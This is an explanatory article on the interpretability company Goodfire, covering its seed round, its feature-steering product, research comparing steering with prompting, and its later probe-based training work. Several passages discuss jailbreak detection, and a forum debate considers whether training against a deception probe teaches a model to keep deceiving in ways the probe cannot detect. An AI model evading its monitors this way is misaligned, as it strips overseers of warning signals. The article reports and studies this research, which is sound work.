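# Goodfire's $7 million seed round and the commercial bet on interpretability

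## What was the seed round, and who was behind it?

Goodfire is a San Francisco company that studies how AI models work internally and sells tools built on that research. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded it in 2024, when most such research came from universities and from the large AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On 15 August 2024 the company announced a $7 million seed round and a plan to let ordinary software developers inspect and edit a language model's inner workings.

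Goodfire raised the money in a seed round, a startup's first substantial sale of shares to investors. Later rounds are called Series A, Series B and so on. Most buyers in a seed round are venture funds. A venture firm pools money from institutions and wealthy people, then spreads it over many young companies, expecting most to return little and a few to return a great deal.

Lightspeed Venture Partners led Goodfire's $7 million seed round, according to the company's announcement, *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Myra Deng, 2024). The lead investor normally negotiates the terms and invests the most. Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Work-Bench, Juniper Ventures, Mythos Ventures and Bluebirds Capital also took part, along with "several notable angels", individuals who invest their own money. Goodfire planned to spend the money on more engineers and researchers and on its core technology.

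Goodfire did not disclose the round's valuation, the price investors put on the whole company, so outsiders cannot work out how much of it the founders sold. At a valuation of $28 million, including the new money, $7 million would have bought a quarter of the company; at $70 million, it would have bought a tenth. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* gives the valuation at its Series B as $1.25 billion. For the seed round, the company also did not disclose how much each investor put in or name the angel investors. One individual backer, Nathan Labenz, who hosts a podcast on AI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability* that he had invested "a very small amount". He was interviewing Balsam and McGrath, and the episode is the fullest account of how Goodfire began, so most of the founding story comes from two founders talking to one of their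 shareholders.

Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose named in its charter alongside profit. They don't have to put that purpose first, and outsiders generally can't sue to enforce the duty. Goodfire's stated purpose is to advance humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems. Balsam gave Labenz two reasons for choosing a company over a nonprofit. The research needs a lot of computing power, which venture capital can pay for. He also thought research improves when it has to meet real uses, and that customers' willingness to pay tests whether anyone finds it valuable. Ho had made a related argument in favor of for-profit safety companies in a December 2023 essay.

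### What there was to look inside

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers automatically until the model does its task well, so no programmer chooses them. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters, according to VentureBeat's *Goodfire raises $7M for its brain surgery-like AI observability platform*. Anyone who has the model can read every parameter, which makes the common term "black box" slightly misleading, but a person can't work out from those numbers why the model gave one answer and not another.

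Lightspeed's investors saw the commercial problem by comparing language models with ordinary software. An engineer can fix a fault in a normal program by changing the line of code responsible, but a language model has no such line. In *Goodfire* (2024), the firm argued that developers had two imprecise options: train the model further, which is expensive and can change behaviour throughout the model, or reword the prompt by trial and error.

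Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its outputs. In the Labenz interview, McGrath contrasted it with two older approaches. One relates inputs to outputs, for instance by highlighting the parts of an image that most affected the answer. The other builds a simpler model that imitates the original, then explains the simpler model.

Interpretability researchers study activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. Text enters as a list of numbers, and each layer of the network turns one list into another. A single position in such a list, called a neuron, usually doesn't correspond to a single concept. McGrath's example was a neuron in an image model that responds to both car wheels and cat ears. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations, usually spread over many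 neurons, that correspond to a concept people can recognise.

In the eighteen months or so before the seed round, researchers had become much better at finding features inside models. McGrath singled out the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many. He compared the change to biology's move from drawing single cells under a microscope to sequencing in bulk. This progress was the technical reason for starting a company in 2024. A few years earlier, he recalled, interpretability was unfashionable and many people doubted that models contained anything meaningful to find.

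### The founders

Two of the three, chief executive Ho and chief technology officer Balsam, had already built a company together, though it made recruiting software and did no research. Ho started RippleMatch, which uses AI to match job seekers with employers, in 2016 after a frustrating job search in his last year at Yale, according to a company profile by Contrary Research. Balsam was its founding engineer and later its head of AI. RippleMatch reached a Series B, and its backers included Goldman Sachs. Deng credited Balsam with scaling the product to millions of active users.

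Balsam became interested in AI safety through his job. After the release of ChatGPT, he led the work of adding generative AI to RippleMatch's product, and he found the models powerful but very hard to engineer with. The clearest example was bias. A recruiting company has to be able to show that its system treats candidates fairly, and because nobody could show this for a language model, RippleMatch could not use one for some tasks. He began reading the research and concluded that nothing was worth working on except reducing the risks from AI. By Balsam's account, Ho independently reached the same view at about the same time, and the two resigned within a week of each other.

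McGrath supplied the research background. He earned a doctorate in applied mathematics and statistics, joined DeepMind's safety team in 2019, and began working on interpretability there. His projects included language models and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. He told Labenz that he left in 2023, still excited by the field but unsure what to do next. *Thomas McGrath*, his short biography on the website of the research training programme MATS, dates his departure to late that year, while Contrary Research dates it to March 2024. His own two accounts agree and deserve more weight; March may be when he started his next role.

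That stop was South Park Commons, a San Francisco community for technologists who are between projects. While there, McGrath considered what interpretability is good for, a question its critics often ask, and decided that the best way to find out was to start a company. He wrote up his idea. Ho and Balsam were meanwhile talking to people in the field about a very similar plan, and some of those people put the three in touch. McGrath seems to have been the only one of them at South Park Commons. Neither he nor Balsam described the other two as members, although the organisation's portfolio page, *Goodfire*, now lists all three as founders. Contrary Research gives June 2024 as the founding date, which would make the company about two months old when it announced the round.

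The evidence better supports calling McGrath a co-founder of DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team than its founder. Deng wrote that he "founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team", and Lightspeed made the same claim on the same day. Eight months later Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, wrote in Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) that McGrath "co-founded" the team, and Contrary Research also uses "co-founded". McGrath's MATS biography lists what he worked on at DeepMind but mentions no founding role, and he claimed none when Labenz asked for his story. Goodfire now uses softer wording on its website, where it counts "founding members of interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI" among its staff.

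Accounts from DeepMind's side don't identify who founded its language model interpretability team. The team already existed when the researcher Neel Nanda, who was about to join it, spoke to the podcast AXRP (2023). He later took it over when its lead stepped down, according to Robert Wiblin, who doesn't name the lead. McGrath was probably one of several people who started the team. Whether he founded it alone or with others matters little to an investor, since either would make him one of the more experienced people in a young field.

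### The investors

Most of the named backers were general technology investors. Lightspeed and Menlo are large, long-established Silicon Valley firms that invest in many kinds of companies. Work-Bench is a New York fund that specialises in software for big companies. South Park Commons runs an investment fund alongside its community, so it was backing someone it had recently hosted. Deng named Bluebirds Capital without describing it.

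Juniper Ventures is the clearest example of a fund with a safety purpose. The Norwegian risk-management company DNV, which has invested $2.5 million in Juniper's second fund, describes it as "dedicated exclusively" to AI assurance, technology for checking that AI systems are secure and behave as intended. Juniper launched its first fund in 2024, so Goodfire must have been among its earliest investments. In MATS's *Juniper Ventures*, a page recruiting would-be founders, Juniper's partners say they are looking for people who are "incredibly ambitious about technical AI safety" and cite Goodfire as the first example of the group those founders would be joining.

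Mythos Ventures is a general AI investor with an interest in safety, rather than a dedicated safety fund. Vishal Maini, a former DeepMind researcher, set it up in 2023 with $14 million from more than four dozen investors, according to Bloomberg News' *Google DeepMind Alum Raises $14 Million for New AI Venture Firm* (2023). A LessWrong directory, *AI Safety and Entrepreneurship*, lists it alongside Juniper as a source of money for founders in AI safety. In its launch post, however, Mythos called its team "generalists" who would back anything from hardware to consumer applications, and its first investments included a company that carves stone with robots and another that automates property valuations for a land tax. In the same post, the firm also committed to reducing AI risk, partly by examining a startup's risks before investing.

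One of the seven named firms invested only in safety, and a second considered it important. Their share of the $7 million was probably small, since Mythos's whole fund was twice the size of the round and a fund of that kind spreads its money over many companies. Unless the unnamed angels invested unusually large amounts, ordinary venture capital firms paid for most of Goodfire's first year and expected the usual venture returns.

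Deng did not mention that Menlo's stake was connected to Anthropic. Das later explained that Menlo bought it through the Anthology Fund, a $100 million programme that the two firms had launched in July 2024, and that Goodfire was one of the fund's first investments. Das wrote that Menlo "co-lead[s]" the fund with Anthropic, but all the money was Menlo's. Anthropic described the programme as "financed by Menlo" and offered the startups $25,000 of credits for its models and access to its products and research. According to Menlo Ventures' *Powering AI Innovation*, senior Anthropic people, including its president Daniela Amodei, were to work closely with Menlo's investment team and host demonstration days. Neither firm said whether Anthropic had a vote on individual investments.

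Under those terms, Anthropic got no shares in Goodfire from the seed round, but it did get an early view of a company that meant to commercialise research on features, much of it done by Anthropic's own researchers. Menlo had been a shareholder in Anthropic since early 2023. The fund did not require startups to use Claude, and "trust and safety tooling" was one of its five target areas. Goodfire was still a slightly odd fit for a fund meant to encourage building with Anthropic's technology, because its founders were planning a first demonstration on Llama, Meta's family of models. Anyone can download Llama's parameters, whereas Anthropic keeps the internals of its Claude models to itself. In April 2025 Anthropic bought into Goodfire's Series A, which Das called Anthropic's first direct investment in another company.

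The announcement also left out that Nick Cammarata, whom Deng quoted to vouch for Goodfire, was an adviser to the company. Lightspeed's post of the same day listed him as one, and Balsam called him one in the Labenz interview. Deng introduced him as "a leading interpretability researcher formerly at OpenAI", so readers would take him for an outside expert when he said that Goodfire's was "the best team" to close the gap between research and practical use. Startups often pay their advisers in shares, but neither Lightspeed nor Balsam mentioned whether Goodfire did so.

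Cammarata was qualified to judge. He had co-written a paper showing that one language model can label the neurons of another, a technique Goodfire needed to name features in bulk. But his praise is better read as a colleague's than as an independent reviewer's, and by April 2025 Das was listing him as a member of Goodfire's team.

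## What product did Goodfire promise, and did the method work?

Goodfire promised a tool that would let developers find concepts, or "features," inside a language model and turn them up or down. It released one within about four months. Turning up a feature changes what a model writes, but researchers found that simply instructing the model in writing worked much better. Better ways of choosing features have since narrowed the gap but not closed it.

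### The pitch

Lightspeed argued that training is costly and coarse and that prompting is trial and error. It presented Goodfire's approach as a third option, in which engineers would edit a model's internals directly, without retraining. Nnamdi Iregbulem, the partner behind the investment, called the planned product an "IDE for Software 2.0". An IDE, or integrated development environment, is the program in which a developer writes, runs and debugs code. "Software 2.0" is the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's name for neural networks, where training takes the place of writing code. Iregbulem argued that programmers had spent decades building tools for ordinary software but had almost none for neural networks.

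In an email to VentureBeat, Ho compared the process to brain surgery and described three steps. Goodfire would first map which of the model's neurons correspond to which concepts and tasks. It would then give developers a visual interface for finding the parts of the model responsible for a problem. Finally, the developer would strengthen or remove a feature. Ho said this would allow "very precise changes", which were the method's main attraction over further training.

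To show that businesses needed this, Deng cited a McKinsey survey in which, she wrote, 44% of business leaders had suffered a negative consequence "due to unintended model behavior". McKinsey's *The state of AI in early 2024* reported more broadly that 44% of respondents said their organisations had experienced at least one negative consequence from using generative AI. Inaccuracy was the most common, followed by cybersecurity and explainability. An inaccurate answer is fairly close to what Deng meant, but a company can have a security problem with a model that behaves exactly as intended. The figure also doesn't measure how many of these companies wanted to edit a model's internals, since they could respond to wrong answers by checking the output or using a different model.

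### How steering works

Goodfire's method starts with the activations at one layer of a model, a list of numbers *x*. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) first turns that list into feature strengths:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a table of weights and b_enc a list of offsets, and the SAE learns both in training. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result, *f*, has one entry per feature. It is much longer than *x*, but most of its entries are zero for any given piece of text. The SAE then tries to rebuild the original activations from those strengths:

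x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, the pattern that the feature adds to the activations when it is active. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + β × (sum of the entries of f)

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones. The second, weighted by β, penalizes feature strengths, which pushes the SAE to rebuild each activation from few features. Neither term refers to human concepts. Researchers hope that the few features used for each activation will be meaningful, but someone has to label them afterwards. Goodfire had Claude do this by showing it passages that activated a feature and asking what they had in common.

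Steering changes one entry of *f* and leaves everything else alone. Take a toy activation with two numbers, x = (3, 1), and a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 2. The feature contributes 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and everything else contributes the remaining (1.8, −0.6). Raising the strength to 5 adds three more units of the direction:

(3, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, 3.4)

Setting the strength to 0 removes the feature's contribution and leaves (1.8, −0.6). The model then runs its remaining layers on the altered numbers. SAEs never rebuild activations perfectly, so Goodfire added back, unchanged, the part its SAE had missed. Otherwise every edit would also have damaged that part.

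Most early SAE research had used small models, but by August 2024 there was evidence that the method could work on large ones. That year Anthropic extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and used one of them to steer the model towards answers about the Golden Gate Bridge. OpenAI also published work on scaling up SAEs. Anthropic's demonstration showed that a feature could control a model's behaviour, but a developer could have got much the same result by prompting the model to talk about the bridge.

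### What Goodfire released

Goodfire's first release, on 25 September 2024, was a chat interface to the small model Llama 3 8B, with controls for the model's features. McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* that some features were easy to steer with, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. They guessed that a model may spread one feature over several layers, so that an edit at a single layer changes only part of it.

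They also found "echo" features, near-duplicates that respond to similar text. The penalty in the loss allows these because it is the same for two features at half strength as for one at full strength. Strengthening one echo was usually enough to bring out a behaviour, but suppressing a behaviour often meant turning down several. That is awkward for a product meant to fix faults, which usually requires suppressing something.

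Ember followed on 23 December. It was an API, a service that a developer's own program calls over the internet, and it ran Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. It could not edit closed models such as Claude or GPT-4. Goodfire's *Quickstart* lists three ways to find features:

- Feature search looks for features whose labels match a description, such as "pirate".
- Contrastive search takes two sets of example conversations, one showing the wanted behaviour and one the unwanted, and looks for features that tell them apart.
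- Auto Steer needs only a short request, such as "be funny".

Auto Steer automates the most work for the developer. According to *Mind the Coherence Gap*, an outside test of the tool, Auto Steer generates examples that do and don't show the requested behaviour, finds the features that distinguish them, and then tunes the strength of each feature.

Developers could also make edits conditional, such as stopping a reply if its pirate features rose above 0.75. Goodfire used the same mechanism to build a version of Llama that turned up its refusal feature whenever it detected a jailbreak, a prompt meant to bypass a model's safety training. Contrary Research recounts another Goodfire demonstration in which the model could describe Brad Pitt only in vague terms, such as "a very interesting character", after its celebrity features were turned down.

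The early users Goodfire named were the Japanese internet company Rakuten, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and Haize Labs, a startup that tests models by attacking them. It said its partners were using Ember to raise scores on safety benchmarks, look for scientific knowledge inside specialised models and investigate how models handle personal data, but it did not say which partner was doing what. A month before the launch, more than 200 researchers in 15 countries used Goodfire's tools at a hackathon.

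Goodfire's claim that Ember was "the first hosted mechanistic interpretability API" is doubtful. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model features, says it has hosted one since March 2024, before Goodfire existed. Ember's distinction was probably the size of the model it offered.

On 10 January 2025 Goodfire released the SAEs behind Ember for anyone to download. On average, 91 features were active at a time in the smaller model and 121 in the larger, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. By April 2025 Goodfire was calling Ember a general-purpose interpretability platform and describing the Llama service as an early application. Goodfire withdrew support for the demo interface and the API in February 2026, according to AI Engineer, which runs the conference where Goodfire's Mark Bissell had demonstrated Ember the previous year. Developers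 who downloaded the SAEs can still run them.

Goodfire's launch-day test showed that steering a model's style more strongly can make its answers less accurate. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate. A little pirate speech appeared at strength 0.4, and the style changed completely at about 0.5. At 0.6 most of the facts were still right, apart from the galaxy's size. At 1 many were wrong, with some measurements converted into knots, and at 1.4 every factual claim was false. Claude, which graded the answers for style and coherence, still gave them high marks. The test did not compare steering with a prompt telling the model to talk like a pirate, which would have been the obvious alternative for a customer.

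### Comparisons with simpler methods

Stanford researchers published that comparison a month later in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). They tested steering on two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public set of SAEs. For each concept, they gave the steered model ten ordinary instructions, using five to choose the best steering strength and the other five to test it.

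A language model gave each answer three grades of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, a kind of average that falls sharply when one grade is low. An answer graded 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a 0 on any grade makes the overall score 0, so an answer that talks about bridges and ignores the question gets no credit.

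Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen text containing the concept above a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table gives averages over both models.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
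| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Difference-in-means is about the simplest steering method. It averages the activations on texts that contain a concept, subtracts the average on texts that don't, and uses the result as the direction. It beat the SAEs at both tasks. Prompting also gained much more than the SAEs from a larger model. It scored about 0.7 on the 2B model and 1.07 on the 9B, while the SAEs stayed below 0.2 on both. Both models are small by commercial standards, but if that pattern continues, steering will be least useful to customers with the best models.

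AxBench did not test Ember. Goodfire had trained its SAEs on conversations and built Auto Steer to choose several features at once, whereas Wu and colleagues steered with one feature at a time from someone else's SAEs. They acknowledged that the automatic labels tended to describe particular words and miss broader ideas, which explains some of the SAEs' poor performance. They did not test whether steering still works when a user tries to override the developer's instructions, as in Goodfire's jailbreak demonstration, where steering could have an advantage over a prompt.

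Still, prompting is free and every customer already knows how to do it, so it is the right baseline for judging a commercial product. Goodfire had by then softened its claim. In August 2024, Deng had written that interpretability could reduce the need for trial-and-error prompting. By November, *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (Ho, 2024) presented steering as an addition to prompting, not a replacement.

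The next bad result came in March 2025 from McGrath's old team at Google DeepMind. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting prompts written with harmful intent. They expected SAEs to do well on jailbreaks absent from the training data, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn coincidental patterns in that data.

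Instead, an ordinary linear probe, a simple classifier that reads all the activations at once, did best on the new jailbreaks, with an AUROC of 0.999. A detector using a single SAE feature could not even fit the training examples. One using about 20 features fitted them but did clearly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Even a probe that read the SAE's reconstructed activations, and so could use every feature, did worse than one reading the originals, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information.

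SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts. The researchers cleaned the data before running the comparison, which helped the linear probe too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could catch such flaws about as well.

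Smith and colleagues said they changed direction because several groups, including the AxBench team, had got similar results on different tasks, and that their own result would not have been enough. They made basic SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in it, but kept SAEs as one tool for investigating puzzling behaviour.

### Better features, and the shape of concepts

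Defenders of SAEs have mostly argued that AxBench steered with the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, pointed out that researchers usually pick a feature by the text that activates it. A feature that responds to text about baseball may do little to make a model write about it. When Arad and colleagues picked features by their effect on the output, SAEs closed most of the gap with the other methods. This fits a result in AxBench, where choosing features with labelled examples made the SAEs much better at detection and slightly worse at steering.

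Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) had more success in *Steering LLMs?*, and their results complicate that explanation. They matched topic tags that users had given to Stack Exchange posts with the SAE features that best predicted each tag. They then filtered the matches by effect on output, kept the 50 best and tuned the steering strength separately for each. On Gemma 2 9B, steering with these features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA. Without the output filter, the scores fell only modestly. So features chosen by what activates them can steer well, provided the labels are good.

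The test used only the best 50 matches, so it measured SAEs at their best. A developer who needs to change one particular behaviour may not find a good feature for it. Even with the best matches, prompting beat steering. Jørgensen and Hansen thought that comparison a little unfair, because developers train these models to follow prompts, but they still didn't recommend steering for commercial use. They called it "controlled damage" to the model and saw more promise for it in research, where changing a feature and watching the output is a good way to check whether its label is right.

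Later work has not settled how to choose features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) observes that SAEs often split one concept among several narrower features, and suggests steering with related features together. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, which tried to reproduce Anthropic's bridge experiment with a different landmark, found little benefit from combining features. Its refined steering did better than AxBench would suggest, but again worked less well than a one-line instruction. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that the arrangement of an SAE's directions partly predicts which features will be easy to steer, before anyone runs the model. On one of the models tested, though, it predicted whether a feature could be steered at all but not how much steering a responsive feature would need.

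A more basic worry is that SAEs may not find the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a test on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew in advance. Three of four leading SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. An SAE can evidently do well on the first term of its loss even when most of its features are wrong.

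Goodfire's researchers now give a geometric reason for the trouble with steering. An SAE represents each feature as a straight line in the space of activations, so strengthening a feature means moving further along its line. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show that many concepts lie on curves or curved surfaces, which mathematicians call manifolds. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the days of the week form a loop. SAEs tend to cover such a shape with many overlapping features, each responding to part of it, which the paper calls "dilution". The paper's co-authors include McGrath and Atticus Geiger, who also worked on AxBench.

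A simplified example shows why this matters for steering. If the seven days were evenly spaced round a circle of radius 1, Wednesday could be at (1, 0) and Thursday at about (0.62, 0.78). Adding one unit of the Thursday direction to Wednesday would give (1.62, 0.78), which is 1.8 from the centre and well outside the circle, where the model's activations don't normally fall. Moving gradually from Wednesday's typical activation to Thursday's would stay much closer to the circle. When Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama this second way, its answers changed smoothly and predictably.

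They conclude that many of the negative findings come from reading and steering features one at a time, and that SAEs may still hold the right information, scattered across features. This conclusion is more favorable to SAEs than DeepMind's, but it counts against Ember, whose basic operation was to set the strength of individual features. They try to recover the scattered information by looking for groups of features that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. This method recovered some known shapes and found new ones. They still call it unreliable, because many features respond to a mixture of things, and consider it the best option only until someone builds a replacement for the SAE.

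## How did Goodfire's work change after the seed round?

Goodfire moved away from steering finished language models, which had been the weak part of its 2024 plan, and found other uses for reading model internals. By late 2026 it was searching models trained on biological data for new scientific findings, using internal signals to guide training, and selling monitors that check a model while it runs. This newer work depends mostly on reading activations accurately, which even simple probes can do well.

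### Scientific discovery

A network trained on DNA may pick up patterns that no biologist has described, whereas a feature inside a language model usually corresponds to something a person already knows, because people wrote most of the text it learned from. Before Goodfire existed, McGrath co-wrote a paper on extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters. Goodfire calls that paper the first proof of concept for this side of its work.

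Goodfire's first large biological project was on Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute, a nonprofit biology laboratory in California, released in February 2025. Arc trained it only to predict the next letter in about nine trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life, without labels showing where genes start or what they do. Goodfire trained an SAE on the model's activations, much as it had for Llama, but it couldn't rely on Claude to label the features. Instead, the researchers compared where each feature was active with existing maps of known genes.

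Many features matched. Some were active at the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of a gene, and others corresponded to structures in the protein that a gene encodes. One was active both on viral DNA in the genome of the bacterium *E. coli* and on the snippets of viral DNA that bacteria store in their CRISPR immune system, which suggests that it tracked viral origin more generally. This was good evidence that Evo 2 had learned real biology without labels, but a comparison with known genes can only confirm what biologists have already found. A feature that matches no known biology could be a discovery or noise.

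The Alzheimer's project, published in January 2026, examined a model that Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, had trained on the DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood, including chemical marks that help switch genes on and off. The model helped distinguish blood samples from people with and without Alzheimer's, but nobody knew how. Goodfire examined the model's internals and concluded that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments, which the company described as a new class of marker for the disease. The researchers then built a much simpler classifier from fragment lengths and tested it on a separate group of patients. They reported that it carried over to the new group better than classifiers built on previously known kinds of marker.

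This check is useful because it doesn't depend on the interpretability method being right. Anyone with suitable blood samples can test a candidate marker. Goodfire called the result the first major finding in natural science to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. A diagnostic test is still some way off. The way a clinic stores and processes blood can change fragment lengths, so researchers would need larger trials across many clinics.

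### Intentional design

Gradient descent trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters so that it does slightly better on the current examples. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published on 5 February 2026, McGrath complained that developers have to accept everything a model would learn from an example or none of it. He took a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate, and used SAE features to list what training on it would strengthen. The list included arithmetic and pirate speech, but also incidental habits such as opening sentences with "So".

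Goodfire calls choosing from that list "intentional design". A developer could ask the model to stop talking like a pirate, and the training system would discard the pirate speech but keep the arithmetic. Deleting the pirate direction from each update doesn't work, because the model finds another way to represent pirate speech. McGrath wrote that other algorithms do work and named several published methods that had inspired Goodfire, but he didn't describe the company's own. He said Goodfire's techniques could so far shape only relatively simple behaviours.

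Goodfire's first published experiment under this heading was less ambitious. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens whatever scores well. Scoring is easy in maths, where a computer can check the answer, but takes more work for hallucinations, the false claims that language models make up, because someone has to look up each claim. Prasad and colleagues trained probes to predict the fact-checker's verdict from the model's activations, then used those predictions as the reward.

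They worked with Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out the claims in Gemma's answers and checked them by web search. Gemini also graded Gemma's attempts to repair false claims. The researchers used these labels to train four probes:

- One finds the factual claims in an answer.
- One estimates how likely each claim is to be false.
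- One grades retractions, in which Gemma withdraws a claim.
- One grades corrections, in which Gemma replaces a claim with a true one.

Whenever the probes flagged a claim, the system prompted Gemma to keep, retract or correct it and to write the new text. The reward was the probe's score multiplied by two scores from the original Gemma, one for legibility and one for staying on topic. Gibberish therefore gets a low reward even if the probe scores it highly.

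For every 100 hallucinations the original model produced, the finished system produced 58 fewer. Training Gemma accounts for only 10 of those 58. Another 35 disappeared because the system wrote its repairs into the answer as it went, which made later sentences less likely to repeat or build on a mistake. The repairs corrected the remaining 13 directly. To reach these figures, the system generated 32 candidate repairs for each flagged claim and used the probes to choose among them.

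Goodfire's claim that it cut hallucinations by half therefore applies to the whole system, not to the model alone. Running the same probes alongside the original Gemma, with no new training, reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%. The probes caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims, and Gemma mishandled 42% of the ones they caught.

The side effects were small. The trained model made about 63 factual claims per answer, as before, so it hadn't simply become vaguer. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks changed by a point or less, except for a two-point fall on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the results, so the evaluation could share Gemini's mistakes. The researchers audited labels by hand to try to catch these.

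Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimated that using Gemini for the same job would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. Goodfire put the cost of all 360 or so steps at roughly $2,500 in its blog post on the work, *Features as Rewards*. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but both are far below the estimate for Gemini. Developers would also have to pay for the labels used to train the probes.

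### Can a developer train on a signal and still trust it?

Critics raised an objection against Goodfire almost at once, in the forum discussion *goodfire and training on interpretability*. They objected to what they call "the most forbidden technique", such as rewarding a model during training when a probe detects no deception. The model may become honest, but it may also go on deceiving in a form that the probe can't detect. Its developers would then have lost a tool that might have warned them.

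McGrath had already replied in his essay, where he agreed that simple versions fail in this way. If gradient descent works backwards through the probe, it identifies exactly which activations to change to lower the probe's score. In the hallucination experiment, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the trained model's text. The trained model could therefore raise its reward only by writing different text, not by rearranging its own internals. After training, the researchers also ran the probes on the trained model itself, and the probes selected good repairs about as well as before.

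McGrath also suggested that developers use some interpretability tools in training and keep different ones for testing. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, while a check before release can be slow and thorough. He conceded that the most successful tools rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent the two sets could be. He called all such solutions hypothetical and said they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a leading model.

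The frozen-copy result is evidence against the claim that this kind of training always ruins the probe. But it comes from one mid-sized model and one behaviour, and Prasad and colleagues accepted that more training might change it. Critics also doubt the broader plan of choosing what a model learns from each example. One commenter in the forum discussion argued that this is safe only if developers can interpret every component correctly, because the unwanted behaviour can otherwise move into the parts they don't understand.

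Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind defended the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026). He wasn't fully independent, since McGrath had thanked him for comments on the essay. Nanda argued that all training rewards an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that only experiments can show which stand-ins are dangerous. He was more worried about developers repeatedly retraining a probe during training, because the model may then become hard to probe. He also guessed that training for ordinary skills would damage safety checks less than training against bad behaviour. If so, success with hallucinations may not carry over to deception.

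Some of the people who replied to Nanda disagreed about basic points. One expected reinforcement learning to be worse than working backwards through a probe, because the model might learn to evade many probes instead of one. Another argued that AI developers will adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it hides bad behaviour. More experiments like Goodfire's could settle the first disagreement, but they wouldn't do much to settle the second, which is about how companies will behave.

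### Tracing behaviour to training data

Goodfire uses a less contentious method in its work with Ai2, a research institute that publishes open models. The developer changes the training examples, so the model gets no reward for producing a particular internal signal.

The project concerned preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other. A dataset may hold hundreds of thousands of pairs, and nobody can tell by reading them what they will teach a model together. Goodfire's method, which it calls predictive data debugging, forecasts which behaviours a dataset will strengthen or suppress before the developer pays for a full training run. Goodfire tested it on Olmo 3, for which Ai2 publishes the preference data, the training recipe and copies of the model saved during training.

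Preference training had made Olmo more capable overall, but also more willing to answer harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of the change to training pairs in which the preferred response went along with a harmful request and the other did not. It then tested changes to the data meant to restore the refusals while keeping the general improvement.

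The method also revealed a change that nobody would have thought to test for. One cluster of examples consisted of fan-fiction requests about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, and training on the dataset made Olmo more willing to write such stories. The case is silly, but a developer's usual safety tests miss any problem that nobody has anticipated. Outsiders could do this work because Ai2 publishes its data. Most large developers don't, so the method's likely users are companies debugging their own models.

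### Monitoring models in use

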